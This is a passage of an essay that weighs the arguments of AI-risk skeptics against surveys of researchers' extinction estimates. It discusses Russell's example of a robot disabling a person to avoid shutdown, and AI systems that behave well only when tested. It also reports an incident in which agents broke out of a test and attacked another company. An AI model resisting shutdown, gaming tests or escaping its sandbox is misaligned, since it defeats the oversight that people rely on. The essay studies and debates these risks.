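The best-known objection to the essay doesn't depend on machines having instincts. When LeCun posted the essay on Facebook, a commenter named Elliot Olds replied that a machine told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being switched off, because it couldn't make money afterward. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals give a machine reasons to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on and gaining power. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence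 between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the discussion, which Russell and Bengio joined.

Russell gave the example of a robot that is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off first, with probability p, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The robot gets the coffee with probability 1 − p if it leaves the button alone and with certainty if it presses it, so pressing the button is better however small p is. Russell wrote that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct, only the desire to fetch coffee.

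LeCun replied that he understood the argument and thought it relevant only in a fantasy world whose inhabitants were clever enough to build superintelligent machines and "ridiculously stupid" enough to give them no safeguards. He listed reasons for calm:

- Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to stay on.
- Designers would put safeguard terms in the objective.
- They would also build in a way of adding new terms when the robot misbehaved.
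- Physics limits even the cleverest machine, which remains open to physical attack.
- A second machine built only to stop a rogue one would win every time, given similar computing resources.

If the robot incurs a penalty h for harming the person, pressing the button is worth 1 − h. The robot then presses only when h is smaller than p, so a large enough penalty solves the problem, as LeCun said. He compared leaving out the penalty to building a car without brakes. Richard Mallah, another participant, argued on Russell's side that the real world has too many such exceptions to list, and that commercial pressure would push companies to sell AI before it was safe enough. Russell proposed building machines without fixed objectives that are uncertain about what people want and avoid disturbing things whose value they don't know.

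Zador objected to the example on different grounds. He argued that killing people would be a risky plan for a robot because they would fight back, and that a robot powerful enough not to fear them could just put an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the things he is trying to prevent.

LeCun and Russell drew opposite lessons from Facebook. LeCun, then its chief AI scientist, said that the company had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier, and he offered this as an example of people correcting a bad objective. For Russell, the case showed that a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, which LeCun had said only stupid designers would do. The company did make the mistake, and it noticed in time to change course. Whether that is reassuring depends on how much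 damage the next such system could do before anyone noticed.

LeCun claimed that "existential threats to humanity have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell replied that no one designed climate change, which he said many people regard as at least a near-existential threat. In his view, fossil-fuel companies pursuing profit outmaneuvered the rest of humanity for decades. Climate change is a good counterexample to LeCun's general rule, but it doesn't show that AI will follow the same course.

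Russell also overstated his case when he said, in a magazine interview that LeCun quoted, that giving a machine "any goal whatsoever" gives it a reason to preserve itself. A goal that the machine completes in five minutes gives it that reason for only five minutes, and a strong enough penalty for resisting shutdown can outweigh it. The argument is sound for machines with open-ended goals and imperfect safeguards. LeCun and Russell still disagree about whether designers will get the safeguards right before a machine is powerful enough to exploit the gaps, which can't be settled by mathematical proof.

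Bengio, who moderated, suggested that LeCun and Zador might agree with Russell about the odds but be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. That figure was Bengio's, and LeCun's own estimate of the risk is lower. But a 0.1% chance of killing eight billion people means eight million expected deaths, so someone who accepted Bengio's figure might sound like a skeptic and still have conceded that the danger deserves priority.

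LeCun also wrote that essentially no AI system was autonomous in 2019, because engineers trained a system in advance and it then carried out its task without pursuing an objective of its own. Until somebody had "a hint of a beginning of a design" for an autonomous machine, he said, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. In 2026 he complained at Brown that everybody talks about agents. He considers them badly made, but they act in the world, so that reason for postponing the discussion no longer holds.

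LeCun's comparison with designing laws for people is also harder to defend now. He argued that controlling machines would be much easier because their makers can change their objectives directly. Yet his later design contains a hard-wired cost, and Meta AI gives damage to the agent itself as an example of what that cost would register. Building a robot to avoid breaking itself is good engineering, but it also gives the robot a modest survival drive, which LeCun had said nobody needed to build.

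### Ng from Mars to the airport

Ng's position began as a claim about timing. In 2015 he said that he didn't work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. In the longer quotation in *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("unfriendly AI"), he allowed that the problem was possible. He said that Mars might be crowded and polluted in hundreds of years, and that people would ask how anyone could fail to care, but that working on it now wouldn't be productive. In an interview from his years at Baidu, Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he said he saw no "realistic path" from the systems engineers were building to the feared outcome. He repeated the Mars comparison to Stanford GSB (2017) and complained that talk of killer robots was covering up a more serious issue, job losses.

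Ng's comparison of AI risk to overpopulation on Mars works only if the danger is distant and would give plenty of notice. A colony on Mars would fill up over generations, and anyone could count the inhabitants. There is no agreed way to measure how close AI is to human ability, and experts who look at the same systems differ by decades in their estimates.

In June 2023, shortly after Hinton, Bengio and others signed the statement on extinction, Ng wrote that he wanted a real conversation about the subject and that "I don't get how AI poses this risk" (Lang, 2023, *Andrew Ng wants to have a conversation about extinction risk from AI*). He added that he respected many of the signers and would seek out people with thoughtful views. He spoke with Hinton, among others, and according to Analytics India Magazine the two discussed the need for AI researchers to reach a consensus, as climate scientists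 had on climate change.

They didn't reach an agreement. Even if they had, it would have been weak evidence for the convergence claim, because they would have reached it by talking to each other rather than independently.

By September 2026, Ng had stopped asking how AI could cause extinction and was calling the idea "much more science fiction than science". In a Bloomberg TV interview reported by Asianet Newsable, he said the new warnings had left him "quite dismayed". He accepted that AI brings real risks, including cyberattacks, and wanted the industry to work on tests and safeguards. At a New Delhi conference in October, he described the Hugging Face incident as a set of "engineering problems to be solved", according to NDTV Profit (2026).

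In 2015 Ng argued that work on controlling AI was premature. In 2026 he said there was "important engineering work to be done to corral the AI systems" and credited OpenAI with taking it more seriously. It is sensible to change one's mind when the technology changes, and Ng can consistently hold that agents need controlling and that extinction is absurd. But his Mars remark, which was about timing, no longer supports his conclusion, which now rests on the idea that engineers will solve these problems as they come up.

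Ng also said that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in the wall, so people should hold the humans who direct AI responsible. This is a sound rule about liability, and it would stop a company from escaping blame by pointing at its "rogue AI". But it has little bearing on how likely a disaster is, since a bridge can collapse even if its builder is legally responsible for it.

### What aviation had that AI may not

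Ng's main argument in New Delhi was a comparison with aircraft. He said that nobody can control an airplane perfectly, but engineers made planes very safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems, and that AI is now in the middle of the same process. LeCun has used the comparison for years. In 2019 he remarked that early jetliners lost wings, and in June 2023 he told an audience that demanding a plan for safe human-level AI was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one (Fortune, 2023).

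The 1930 version responds to the complaint that nobody can say today how to control a superintelligent machine. Nobody could have written detailed safety rules for jet engines before they existed either, but engineers worked them out later. So not knowing in advance how to control a technology doesn't prove that it will be uncontrollable.

But aircraft engineers learned from crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jetliner to enter airline service, broke up over the Mediterranean. Investigators raised wreckage from the seabed, put another Comet's cabin in a water tank and pressurized it repeatedly until it burst. They traced the failure to metal fatigue, and later aircraft were safer as a result. The crashes killed dozens of people, but others could still find the cause and fix it. That would be impossible after an AI accident that killed everyone or left people permanently unable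 to correct the machines.

Bengio made a similar argument in his last comment in the 2019 exchange. He wrote that a badly chosen objective did limited, local damage while tools and organizations were weak. As they get more powerful, he argued, clever agents can exploit the flaws more easily, and the damage grows until it could threaten all of society, with little time or warning to react.

Ng could reasonably answer that airlines learn from near misses as well as crashes, and that engineers test wings to destruction on the ground. An AI system that breaks out of a test and attacks another company is a near miss of a sort, and the companies can learn from it without anybody dying. The analogy holds up well if dangerous AI fails in small ways first.

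The argument depends mostly on that "if", though. A wing has no way to detect whether it is being tested, so it behaves the same in a test rig as it does over the Atlantic. A capable AI system might be able to tell a test from real use, and if it has reasons of the kind Russell described to avoid being switched off, it could behave well in the test for that reason. The small failures would then stop while the danger remained. Ng and LeCun would have to show that this won't happen or that engineers could detect it, and the history of aviation doesn't help to show either.

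### What survives if LLMs become highly capable

Published lists of "p(doom)" figures, which are experts' estimates of the chance that AI ends in catastrophe, put LeCun's below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid strike. Ng gives no figure and calls the claim "ridiculous". Their policy views are similar. SiliconANGLE (2023) quoted Ng in favor of "thoughtful regulation" but against rules that would hold back development. El Destape's *Está delirando* reports that LeCun worries more about large companies shaping the rules to protect themselves. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that he has accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers in order to have open models (ones that anyone can download and run) outlawed.

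LeCun said in 2023 that LLMs "are not controllable", and he proposed objective-driven systems partly for that reason. If LLMs nevertheless become as capable as the best human experts, his design for safe machines would not help immediately, because the powerful machines would be LLMs. On his own account, they would be hard to control and bad at foreseeing the results of their actions, which is roughly what concerned experts believe. His calm about the next few years therefore depends heavily on his forecast that LLMs will not become that capable, and the growing length of the tasks they can complete in tests is evidence against it.

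LeCun's claim about dominance would still hold in a weaker form, since high intelligence wouldn't create a desire for power by itself. But he would have to account for what LLMs pick up from human writing and answer Russell's argument about open-ended goals. Ng's engineering argument doesn't depend on any limit to LLMs, so it holds up better than anything in LeCun's case except the policy argument. It would be harder to defend, however, because there is less time to find and fix faults as the systems improve.

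| What is in dispute | LeCun | Ng | If LLMs become highly capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | Below 0.01%, less likely than an asteroid strike | Calls extinction claims ridiculous, gives no figure | Depends on the arguments about mechanism |
| Timing | LLMs will never reach human level; other systems will take years to decades | In 2015, perhaps hundreds of years away | LeCun's argument fails, and so does the Mars comparison |
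| Mechanism | No drive to dominate unless people build one; safeguards are feasible | Failures are engineering faults that people can find and fix | The point about drives survives in part; the engineering argument survives if early failures are small and visible |
| Policy | Opposes restrictions on open models and research | Accepts some regulation, opposes rules that stunt development | The worry about concentrated power survives, but freely copied models would carry more risk |

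## What Melanie Mitchell, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue

LeCun and Ng expect engineers to keep powerful machines under control, while Mitchell, Narayanan and Kapoor mostly dispute earlier steps in the argument for existential risk. Mitchell thinks the usual picture of a superintelligent machine rests on mistakes about what intelligence is. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that capable software would quickly gain power over the world, and they deny that anyone has good grounds for estimating the probability of extinction.

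### Mitchell's four fallacies

Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asks why AI research keeps alternating between confident forecasts and disappointment. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human job within twenty years. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, AI's reputation was so poor that people advised her to leave the term "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. She attributes the overconfidence partly to four fallacies.

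Mitchell thinks it is a mistake to treat success at a single task as a step toward general intelligence. Commentators described IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, and later the language model GPT-3, as such a step. She repeats a joke by the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared such claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

Another is to assume that whatever people find easy will be easy for machines. Mitchell cites Ng, who said in 2016 that AI could probably automate, then or soon, any mental task that takes a person less than a second of thought. Walking down a crowded sidewalk without hitting anyone takes no conscious thought, but only because the abilities behind it evolved over a very long time. Computers could manage Go, which is hard for people, but charades was still far beyond them when she wrote.

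The third fallacy Mitchell describes is the use of "wishful mnemonics", names that overstate what a program does. The computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about them in 1976. A programmer who calls a routine UNDERSTAND may persuade himself that it understands something. McDermott advised him to call it G0034 and see whether he could convince anyone that it did any part of understanding. Mitchell thinks the names of tests mislead people in the same way. When AI systems outscored people on tests of "reading comprehension", headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading, though systems can score well on such tests by exploiting statistical patterns in the questions.

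The last fallacy is the belief that intelligence is all in the brain, so a big enough computer with the right software would have it. Mitchell quotes Hinton, who once said that the largest networks were a few orders of magnitude too small and that "I'm sure the hardware people will fix that." She counters with research on embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body. For example, brain systems for abstract thought are closely linked to those that control the senses and movement, and everyday language describes abstract things with physical metaphors.

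The first three fallacies are reasons to distrust forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive. They don't bear on what would happen after that, so someone who expects the danger in fifty years could accept all three. Mitchell's examples of what machines couldn't do also predate the systems that improved quickly on reasoning tests. Her warning about names has held up better, because a test's name can be misleading however well a machine does on it.

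### Whether intelligence comes with sensible goals

Mitchell uses the fourth fallacy against extinction scenarios. Bostrom holds that any level of intelligence could be combined with any final goal, and illustrates this with his paper-clip machine. Russell has a similar example, in which people ask a superintelligent climate control system to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels, and it decides to reduce the human population to zero.

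According to Mitchell, these examples combine traits that may not go together. The machine is ingenious enough to defeat humanity but lacks the common sense to see that nobody wanted it to, and it keeps the speed, precision and programmability of an ordinary computer. She says that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a "pure rationality" separate from emotion and culture. Human intelligence seems to be a tightly connected system that includes desires, a sense of self and a practical understanding of the world. If so, intelligence isn't a single quantity that engineers could increase without changing the machine's goal.

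Mitchell concludes only that it's "not at all clear" that these attributes can be separated. According to the summary of her workshop talk in *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (2021), it would be too hasty to treat them as quirks of human design, because any generally intelligent system might need them to some degree.

One reply to Mitchell is that understanding what people want is different from wanting it too. A con artist succeeds because he understands his victims well. A machine could know that its designers would hate its plan and pursue it anyway, because its training rewarded something else. Common sense would then make the machine more dangerous, since it could predict how people would try to stop it. Mitchell would need to show that human-like understanding brings human-like concern with it, and human history is poor evidence for that.

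The second reply, which also applies to Bender, is that a system can do great harm without human-like understanding, such as a doctor's understanding of a hospital record. Broad and Metz report in *AI could possibly end humanity* (*The New York Times*, September 2026) that people who warn about the longer term worry about companies giving AI systems more autonomy and connecting them to power grids, stock markets and weapons. Coxon's warning was also about what systems can do. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* quotes him predicting machines that can "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources".

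Broad and Metz also quote the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who says that danger from AI is "very far away" and that he worries much more about an escaped virus. He meant to put AI in perspective, but his comparison also supports the second reply, because a virus can be dangerous without understanding anything.

A defender of Mitchell could answer that a virus doesn't have to outwit anyone, whereas taking over the world would mean anticipating governments, armies and millions of frightened people, which takes the common sense she says machines lack. That is a good reason to think a system without common sense would fail at a takeover, though it might kill many people first. But it doesn't apply to a system that has common sense and bad goals, so the dispute still depends on whether a system can have both.

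### What Mitchell said in 2026

Mitchell still objects to describing AI systems in human terms. In an interview with Riley (2026), *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she complained that prominent people call AI systems sentient, devious and scheming. She said politicians "are kind of believing them" and basing policy on these claims. She thinks science fiction has prepared the public to take extreme scenarios more seriously than they perhaps should. She also doubts that LLMs yet have the world models needed to handle new situations.

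Mitchell seems to have become more cautious about embodiment. She told Riley that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence requires a body, though she thinks a body makes learning more efficient. That weakens her case against Bostrom, because research on embodied cognition was her main evidence that intelligence and goals are inseparable. She can still argue that goals depend on culture and social life, and she told Riley that the generality of human intelligence comes more from living in a society than from individual minds.

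Mitchell worries about people trusting machines too much. She cited Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist who warned decades ago that people would do this and give up control to machines "in very harmful ways", and she said his concerns still apply. If a society handed over enough decisions for long enough, it could lose control permanently, though she didn't predict this. She also said that the sharp disagreement among experts shows how uncertain the future is, which is a weaker claim than that the danger is negligible.

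### The Munk Debate

On June 22, 2023, Mitchell and LeCun debated Bengio and Tegmark in Toronto. The motion was "be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" (Munk Debates, *The Munk Debate on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023).

Bengio and Tegmark argued that machines more capable than people might come soon, and that people could misuse or lose control of them. LeCun repeated his case for safety by design. Mitchell said the extinction scenarios were speculative and drew attention away from harms AI already causes.

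Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, according to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. Afterward, Munk Debates reported that only 3% had changed their opinions. The shift went against the motion, leaving a final split of about 64 to 36. LeCun and Mitchell won by the usual rule, which rewards the side that gains votes, but nearly two-thirds of the audience still disagreed with them.

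The result is weak evidence about persuasion and even weaker evidence about AI. A commenter on the same post noted that the voting system failed at the end and that some people may not have followed up by email, so the three-point shift could be due to who happened to vote. About 92% had said beforehand that they could change their minds, but hardly any did. The motion also didn't specify a probability, so someone who thought the chance of extinction was 1% and someone who thought it was 50% could both reasonably have voted for it.

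### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to be important. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compare it to electricity and the internet, which they also consider normal technologies. They reject the view that AI is something like a separate species and call the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They think people can keep control of AI without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs.

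Their argument starts from the difference between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is what it is in a position to change. A program may be the best stock trader in the world and still have no effect on any market until somebody gives it an account, money and permission to trade. People can therefore limit a system's power by limiting its access, however capable it becomes.

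They then argue that AI will change the world slowly. They distinguish between inventing new methods, developing useful products, and adopting those products. Organizations also have to change their routines, and legislatures may have to change the law. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, largely because owners had to redesign buildings and workflows around it. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) add the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. They expect such bottlenecks to remain even if AI learns to improve itself, because better software doesn't change how institutions work.

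Finally, they argue that people can control AI systems without first solving the alignment problem. A company that can't be sure its system has the right goals can still restrict its permissions, monitor what it does, require human approval for important actions and install automatic shutoffs. Banks do much the same with employees, whose motives they can't inspect either. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor say that controlling AI this way "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Their view resembles Ng's confidence in engineering, but it relies on rules and institutions as well as on fixing the machine.

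Slow adoption of AI is good evidence against sudden mass unemployment, which would require most employers to act. It is weaker evidence against catastrophe, which might require only one careless organization to deploy a system quickly, even if others take twenty years to adopt it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also write that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face broke out of a test, so some risk clearly arises before deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that ordinary security measures, such as stronger test environments and tighter permissions, would have prevented the attack. But that answer means control is needed inside the laboratories, which is where worried experts want government oversight.

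How well the controls would work depends partly on how much cleverer a machine can get than its supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander objected that humans did not evolve to be accurate in forecasting contests, so there is little reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the guide that biology doesn't fix human ability, because people perform better as their tools, including AI, improve. That reply works if people's tools stay about as good as the system they are supervising and supervisors don't have to react within seconds.

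*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, makes a less useful criticism, suggesting that the essay remains popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Perhaps they would, but that doesn't identify an error in the essay.

The prediction is also more limited than its title suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor say they describe the "median outcome" and haven't tried to quantify probabilities. A median outcome is the middle of the range of possibilities, so a person could agree that AI will most likely behave like normal technology and still see a 10% chance of disaster. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), that "we're not AI skeptics". He included existential threats among the valid worries and said he was glad that people were researching them.

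### Common ground with AI 2027

The best-known opposing forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become superhuman. In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor said that they and the *AI 2027* team agreed on many points and were preparing a joint statement, which the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini was organizing. Narayanan and Kapoor thought agreement on policy mattered more than agreement on beliefs, and that even the easy policies would be hard to carry out.

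Narayanan and Kapoor also warned against looking for a midpoint between their forecast and that of *AI 2027*. When the *AI 2027* team asked them what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to write a scenario, because they think human decisions leave the outcome open. They added that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong "wholesale than slightly wrong". Averaging the two forecasts would give a moderately fast transformation that neither side expects.

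### Why they reject extinction probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument doesn't depend on how fast AI spreads. They made it in July 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they still listed among their foundational essays in *At a glance* in September 2026. They argue that a forecaster has three ways to try to convince a skeptic, and that none of them works for extinction by AI.

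1. **Past cases.** An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters have tried comparing human extinction by AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows how likely people are to build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.
2. **A tested theory.** Astronomers have never observed an asteroid wiping out humanity, but they have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. They can extend that relationship to large asteroids and estimate how big an impact would ruin world agriculture. Nobody has an equivalent model of AI progress and government responses.
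3. **Judgment with a track record.** A forecaster who can't explain a figure may still deserve trust if her earlier forecasts were accurate. For extinction, nobody has a relevant record.

They argue that forecasts without any of the three are guesses, which vary enormously. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median AI expert said 3%, and the middle half of experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

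Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate their point about track records with a thought experiment. Forecaster F knows the true probability of every event. Forecaster G knows it too but never gives a figure below 1%. F is better, but the two differ only on events with a true chance under 1%, and on those G is off by less than a percentage point. If true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, only one event in a hundred falls in that range. They calculate that if G's floor is ε, telling F from G takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, which squares the gap between forecast and outcome. For a floor of 1%, that is on the order of a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and a trillion under the Brier score.

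Those totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions in the experiment. If they answered the same questions, luck would affect both scores almost equally and mostly cancel out. By a rough calculation, the experiment would then need about a hundred thousand questions under either rule, or about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true chance below 1%. Exaggeration of small risks is therefore hard to detect, but their phrase "empirically undetectable" is too strong.

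Their conclusion still holds after the correction because it rests mostly on the lack of past cases. Even if someone proved her forecasting skill on a thousand unlikely floods and coups, that would be little evidence that she could judge the odds of a machine takeover.

They also give reasons to expect the guesses to run high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, they say, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting, a hobby that overlaps with effective altruism. They leave aside reasons the guesses might run low because, in their view, advocates who use high estimates to argue for restricting people's freedom have to defend those estimates.

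### What forecasters answer

Some critics think the essay misunderstands probability. In *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), an episode of the podcast Doom Debates, the host accused Narayanan and Kapoor of a basic mistake about Bayesian reasoning, which treats a probability as a degree of belief, revised as evidence comes in. On that view, anyone who acts on a question already has a rough probability in mind, and stating it only makes it easier to criticize. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can assign probabilities to unique events, but they object to governments relying on those probabilities without a justification that the public can examine.

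In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus defended using such numbers in policy, arguing that forecasts let the public see who has predicted AI progress accurately and can complement written scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasters' records on AI progress can be checked, because events soon show who was right, but they doubt that skill at predicting test scores carries over to predicting extinction.

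A risk modeler whom Marcus quoted in his newsletter argued that an extinction probability matters only in relation to a particular decision. Suppose a safety rule would cut the chance of extinction by a tenth and do as much harm to society as a million deaths. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, the rule is worth adopting when the chance of extinction is above 0.125%. The median AI expert and the median superforecaster in the tournament would both support it, though their estimates differ about eightfold, so governments can sometimes act sensibly without knowing which expert is right. Someone who accepted LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% would reject the rule.

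Narayanan and Kapoor think this kind of calculation is dangerous. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% guess can seem to justify stopping AI development, so policy can end up resting on a made-up number. They want governments to choose measures that help under a range of risk estimates, including a negligible one, and to reject restrictions on AI development. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, grants that expert guesses may be the best evidence available, but says policymakers can handle uncertainty in ways other than asking for probabilities.

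In a comment on the essay's weakest part, a reader wrote that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or "likely to increase x-risk", as they claim. The reader added that a good policy should also hold up if the risk turns out to be high. Narayanan and Kapoor advise testing policies against the possibility that the danger is negligible, but they should also test them against the possibility that it is high.

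### Low odds and unknown odds

The objections to high estimates apply equally to very low ones. LeCun's figure of less than 0.01% has no past cases, tested theory or track record behind it either. The blogger titotal notes in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that extrapolating from deaths from AI so far would probably give a tiny chance of extinction, but only for current technology, when people are worried about what comes later. Narayanan and Kapoor may be right that advocates of restrictions should have to justify their numbers, but a failure to do so wouldn't show that the risk is low.

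Narayanan and Kapoor mix two claims. They say that controlling AI doesn't seem particularly hard, which implies that the danger is small, and they need evidence for that as much as anyone does. They also say that nobody can justify a figure for the risk, which is no reason to think the danger is either small or large.

To say that the probability is low is to make a claim about AI, whereas to say that no one can state a defensible probability is to make a claim about the people estimating it, which is compatible with a danger of any size. Suppose a driver asks two engineers about an old bridge. One has inspected it and says it will hold. The other says that nobody has inspected it and that any odds she hears are guesses. The first engineer has given her a reason to cross, but the second has given her only a reason to ignore the odds.

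## Counting the researchers who are not famous

Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a probability of extinction, a survey of researchers' guesses can show how many think the danger is negligible. The famous skeptics aren't a representative sample, because reporters picked them partly for their firm opinions. Thousands of people publish AI research and never give an interview. If most of them agreed with LeCun, the convergence claim would be doubtful no matter how many prize winners disagreed with him.

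### What AI Impacts asked

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest round, from October 2023. The team collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and found email addresses for 92% of them. The invitation offered $50 and was vague about the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on it. Of the 18,459 people whose addresses worked, 2,778 (15%) replied.

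Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, at random. About half estimated how likely "future AI advances" were to wipe out humanity or leave it permanently and severely disempowered. This wording is close to the definition of existential risk used here, and someone who expects people to survive but permanently lose control would also give a high estimate. For a quarter of respondents, Grace and colleagues replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The remaining quarter got the first question with a time limit, "within the next 100 years".

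Nearly everyone also answered a question with a different format, in which they had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and divide 100% among several kinds of long-run impact on humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The 2022 round, with 738 respondents, included three of the same four questions.

| Question | Year | Answers | Median | Mean |
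|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 2022 | 149 | 5% | 15.7% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances | 2023 | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Extinction or similar from failure to control AI | 2022 | 162 | 10% | 20.5% |
| Extinction or similar from failure to control AI | 2023 | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Extinction or similar from AI advances within 100 years | 2023 | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
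| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2022 | 559 | 5% | 14% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run impact | 2023 | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

In 2023, 41% to 51% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more on the three extinction questions, depending on the wording, and 38% did so on the question about long-run impact.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Astral Codex Ten cited this survey in defense of the convergence claim. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the same six venues in 2023, and that 2,052 (10%) replied. After the team removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained.

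The median answer to the general question doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10%, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump this far when a small share of respondents change their minds. Across the three extinction questions combined, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more and 26% gave 25% or more. The team thinks the sample has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at those six venues. Many of the people who have warned most loudly about the danger work at these companies, as do many with a commercial reason to play it down.

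### Who replied, and who asked

In 2023 Mitchell examined the claim that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction from our inability to control AI. The claim came from the 2022 round, and she pointed out that only 162 people had answered the question behind it. Half of 162 is 81 people, which is weak support for a statement about a whole profession.

Repeating the survey has answered most of that objection. Four times as many people answered the same question in 2023, and the median stayed at 10%. The general question had nine times as many answers as before, and its mean moved by half a percentage point. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also replies to critics that everyone who finished the survey was asked about something like extinction in two different ways, so a median of 5% or more comes from thousands of people, not just the few hundred who got one wording.

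Researchers quoted in *Scientific American* thought the 2023 survey leaned toward alarm. A larger sample can't settle that, because 85% of the people invited never replied, and those who think the subject is silly may well have ignored the email. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that the people who replied held unusual views and found nothing that would change the results much. The vague invitation and the $50 payment probably reduced this bias. About 95% of those who replied completed the survey, so few can have quit when they reached the questions on extinction.

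The people who ran the survey had ties to effective altruism. In their acknowledgments, Grace and colleagues thank MacAskill, Tallinn, Tegmark and Kokotajlo, among dozens of others. They couldn't tell thousands of anonymous researchers what to answer, but they chose the questions, and that choice matters a great deal here. Bengio is also on the list of respondents who agreed to be named, so a reader who adds the survey to a tally of famous names counts him twice, though one answer in 2,778 makes almost no difference to a median.

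### How wording changes the answer

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more probable than extinction from AI overall. But researchers asked about loss of control gave a median of 10%, while those asked the general question gave a median of 5%. Different people answered the two questions, so no respondent contradicted themselves. By a rough calculation, chance alone would produce so large a gap between the means less than one time in a hundred.

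Psychologists call the underlying error the conjunction fallacy. A specific story often seems more likely than the broader category it belongs to, because it is easier to picture. A pollster could therefore get a higher number by naming a mechanism than by leaving it out.

Asking respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes, by contrast, lowers their estimates of disaster, because assigning probability to good and middling outcomes leaves less for the worst one. That question asked respondents to assume that powerful machines would exist, which should have raised their estimates. The mean was still only 9%, compared with 16.2% on the general question. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) also notes that Zhang and colleagues found a median of 2% in a separate survey with a similar question.

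Similar effects appear in the forecasts of when human-level machines will arrive. In 2023 the combined forecast gave an even chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and every *occupation* by 2116. The dates are about seventy years apart, although the two events are nearly the same, since an occupation is made of tasks. In the 2024 round the gap was still 56 years.

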